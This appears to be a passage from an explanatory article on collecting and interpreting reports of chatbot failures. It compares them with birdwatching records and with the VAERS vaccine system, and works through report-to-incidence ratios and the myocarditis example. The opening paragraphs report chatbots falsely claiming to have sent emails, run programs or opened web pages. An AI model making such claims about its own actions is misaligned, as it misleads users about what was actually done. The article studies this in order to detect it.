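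But a transcript alone may not be enough to tell whether a claim is false. "I've sent the email" reads the same whether or not the email went out. The nearest equivalent of examining a frog in the hand is to check the claim against evidence from outside the transcript. The WildChat service had no tools, so any claim there to have run a program or opened a web page had to be false. Tang and colleagues could compare each claim with a record of the tools the model had called. In a consumer app, the user may have to look in her sent folder.

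The project should separate reports that nobody can check from those that reviewers have disproved. If 8 of the 20 unconfirmed reports could not be checked, the number of true reports could be anywhere from 84 to 106.

Unlike birdwatchers, chatbot volunteers can also rerun a prompt and change one condition at a time. Tang and colleagues did this by adding a paragraph that told the models what they could and couldn't do after a conversation ended. The paragraph cut the open-weight models' failures nearly in half when the requests were impossible, but it made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool they could have used.

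### Unequal reporting and vaccine side effects

Many reporting systems receive only complaints and can't sample unreported cases. Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a method for AI systems called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action.

Dai and colleagues contrast two existing US systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned, which have to respond, but they know of no enforcement or legislation that came from looking at the complaints together. VAERS, the vaccine system described earlier, is used to look for patterns across many reports, so a single report needn't be true or complete.

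Unequal reporting can create a false pattern, though, and an earlier paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), works out by how much. It defines a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of real cases. In the invented chatbot project, this ratio is 140/183, or about 0.77. It is higher than the 46 percent of cases that volunteers caught because it also counts false reports.

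The administrator rarely knows the report-to-incidence ratio but may be willing to assume a limit on how much it differs between groups. Suppose a group's share of the reports is *β* times its share of the population, and its ratio is at most *k* times the average. The group's true risk is then at least *β*/*k* times the average. For example, a group with 1.75 times its share of reports and a ratio at most 1.25 times the average has at least 1.4 times the average risk.

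Dai, Gradu and colleagues tested the approach on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared each age and sex group's share of the reports with its estimated share of the people vaccinated, and updated the test as each report arrived. Depending on the settings, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between February 22 and April 20, 2021. It would have flagged males aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612 reports, in May or early June. Most of that group became eligible only in May.

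The researchers tested a side effect they already knew about. They suggest that someone could have chosen myocarditis in early 2021 because doctors had published individual cases. The result also depends on the assumption that no group files false reports at more than two or three times the average reporting rate. VAERS reports can't confirm that, and publicity about young men might have made doctors more likely to report their cases.

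Version B accounts for 40 percent of the sessions in the invented project and 57 percent of the reports, so its share of reports is 1.43 times its share of sessions. If its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its true rate per session is at least 1.14 times the average. If B's users might be 50 percent more likely than average to report a real case, the reports are no evidence that B is worse. These figures also ignore chance, which the test on VAERS accounted for. The project can investigate further by reading more of each version's unreported sessions. Its checklists also show each version's share of use, which a system that collected only complaints would have to get from the company.
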